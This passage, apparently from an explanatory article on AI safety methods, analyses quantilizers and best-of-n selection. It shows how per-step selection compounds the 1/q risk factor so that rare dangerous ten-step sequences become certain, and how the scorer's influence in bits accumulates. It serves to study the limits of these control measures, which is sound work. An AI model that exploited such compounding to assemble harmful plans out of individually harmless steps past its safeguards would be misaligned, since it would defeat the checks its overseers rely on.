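Rates this small matter when a model has many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. If one answer in 100 million were dangerous, a billion queries a day would produce about ten dangerous answers. Best-of-100 selection with a scorer that happened to prefer them would produce about a thousand.

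### Long chains of decisions

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice, but an agent makes many. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and people take each step 10% of the time. They would complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. If each of those steps scores higher than the alternatives, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time completes the sequence every time.

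Harm is less of a concern when each decision is a separate task with its own possible harm, because the harms then add up and their expected total is still at most 1/q times that of imitation. The 1/q factors multiply when steps that are harmless individually are dangerous in combination.

Selecting among complete plans restores the original guarantee, because the whole sequence then counts as one action. But it loses most of the added ability. If each step of a useful ten-step plan requires a choice the model makes 10% of the time, only about one sampled plan in 10 billion will contain all ten choices, which is too rare to find with any practical number of samples.

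Voting at each step keeps rare faults rare even over thousands of steps, as long as each fault is rare given the steps before it. But it can combine parts of incompatible plans. If 60% of samples would go around an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right, the first vote picks left, but a later vote may favour a move that makes sense only after going right.

### How much the selector can add

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is little more than an optimizer with a short output. Given a fixed list of samples from the base distribution, an optimizer that can output only n bits can name any of the first 2^n entries, and the best of these will usually be in roughly the top 1/2^n of the distribution. So an optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits does about as well as a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q, to within a few bits. Researchers had already considered restricting a powerful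 AI's outputs as a way to control it and mostly found the idea unsatisfactory, so the critics see no reason to expect more from quantilizers.

The comparison holds for performance, but it leaves out where the content comes from. An optimizer that writes its own short message can write anything that fits, while one that picks from a list of human-like plans can only return a human-like plan, however badly it chooses. The limit on bits is therefore useful to the extent that nearly everything on the list is safe.

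The scorer's influence, measured in bits, adds up when selection is repeated. Best-of-25 lets the scorer contribute at most 4.6 bits to an answer, and best-of-1,000 about 10. If an agent picks the best of 1,000 continuations at each of 100 steps, its scorer can contribute up to about 1,000 bits, enough to make a sequence of actions 10^300 times as likely as it was under imitation.
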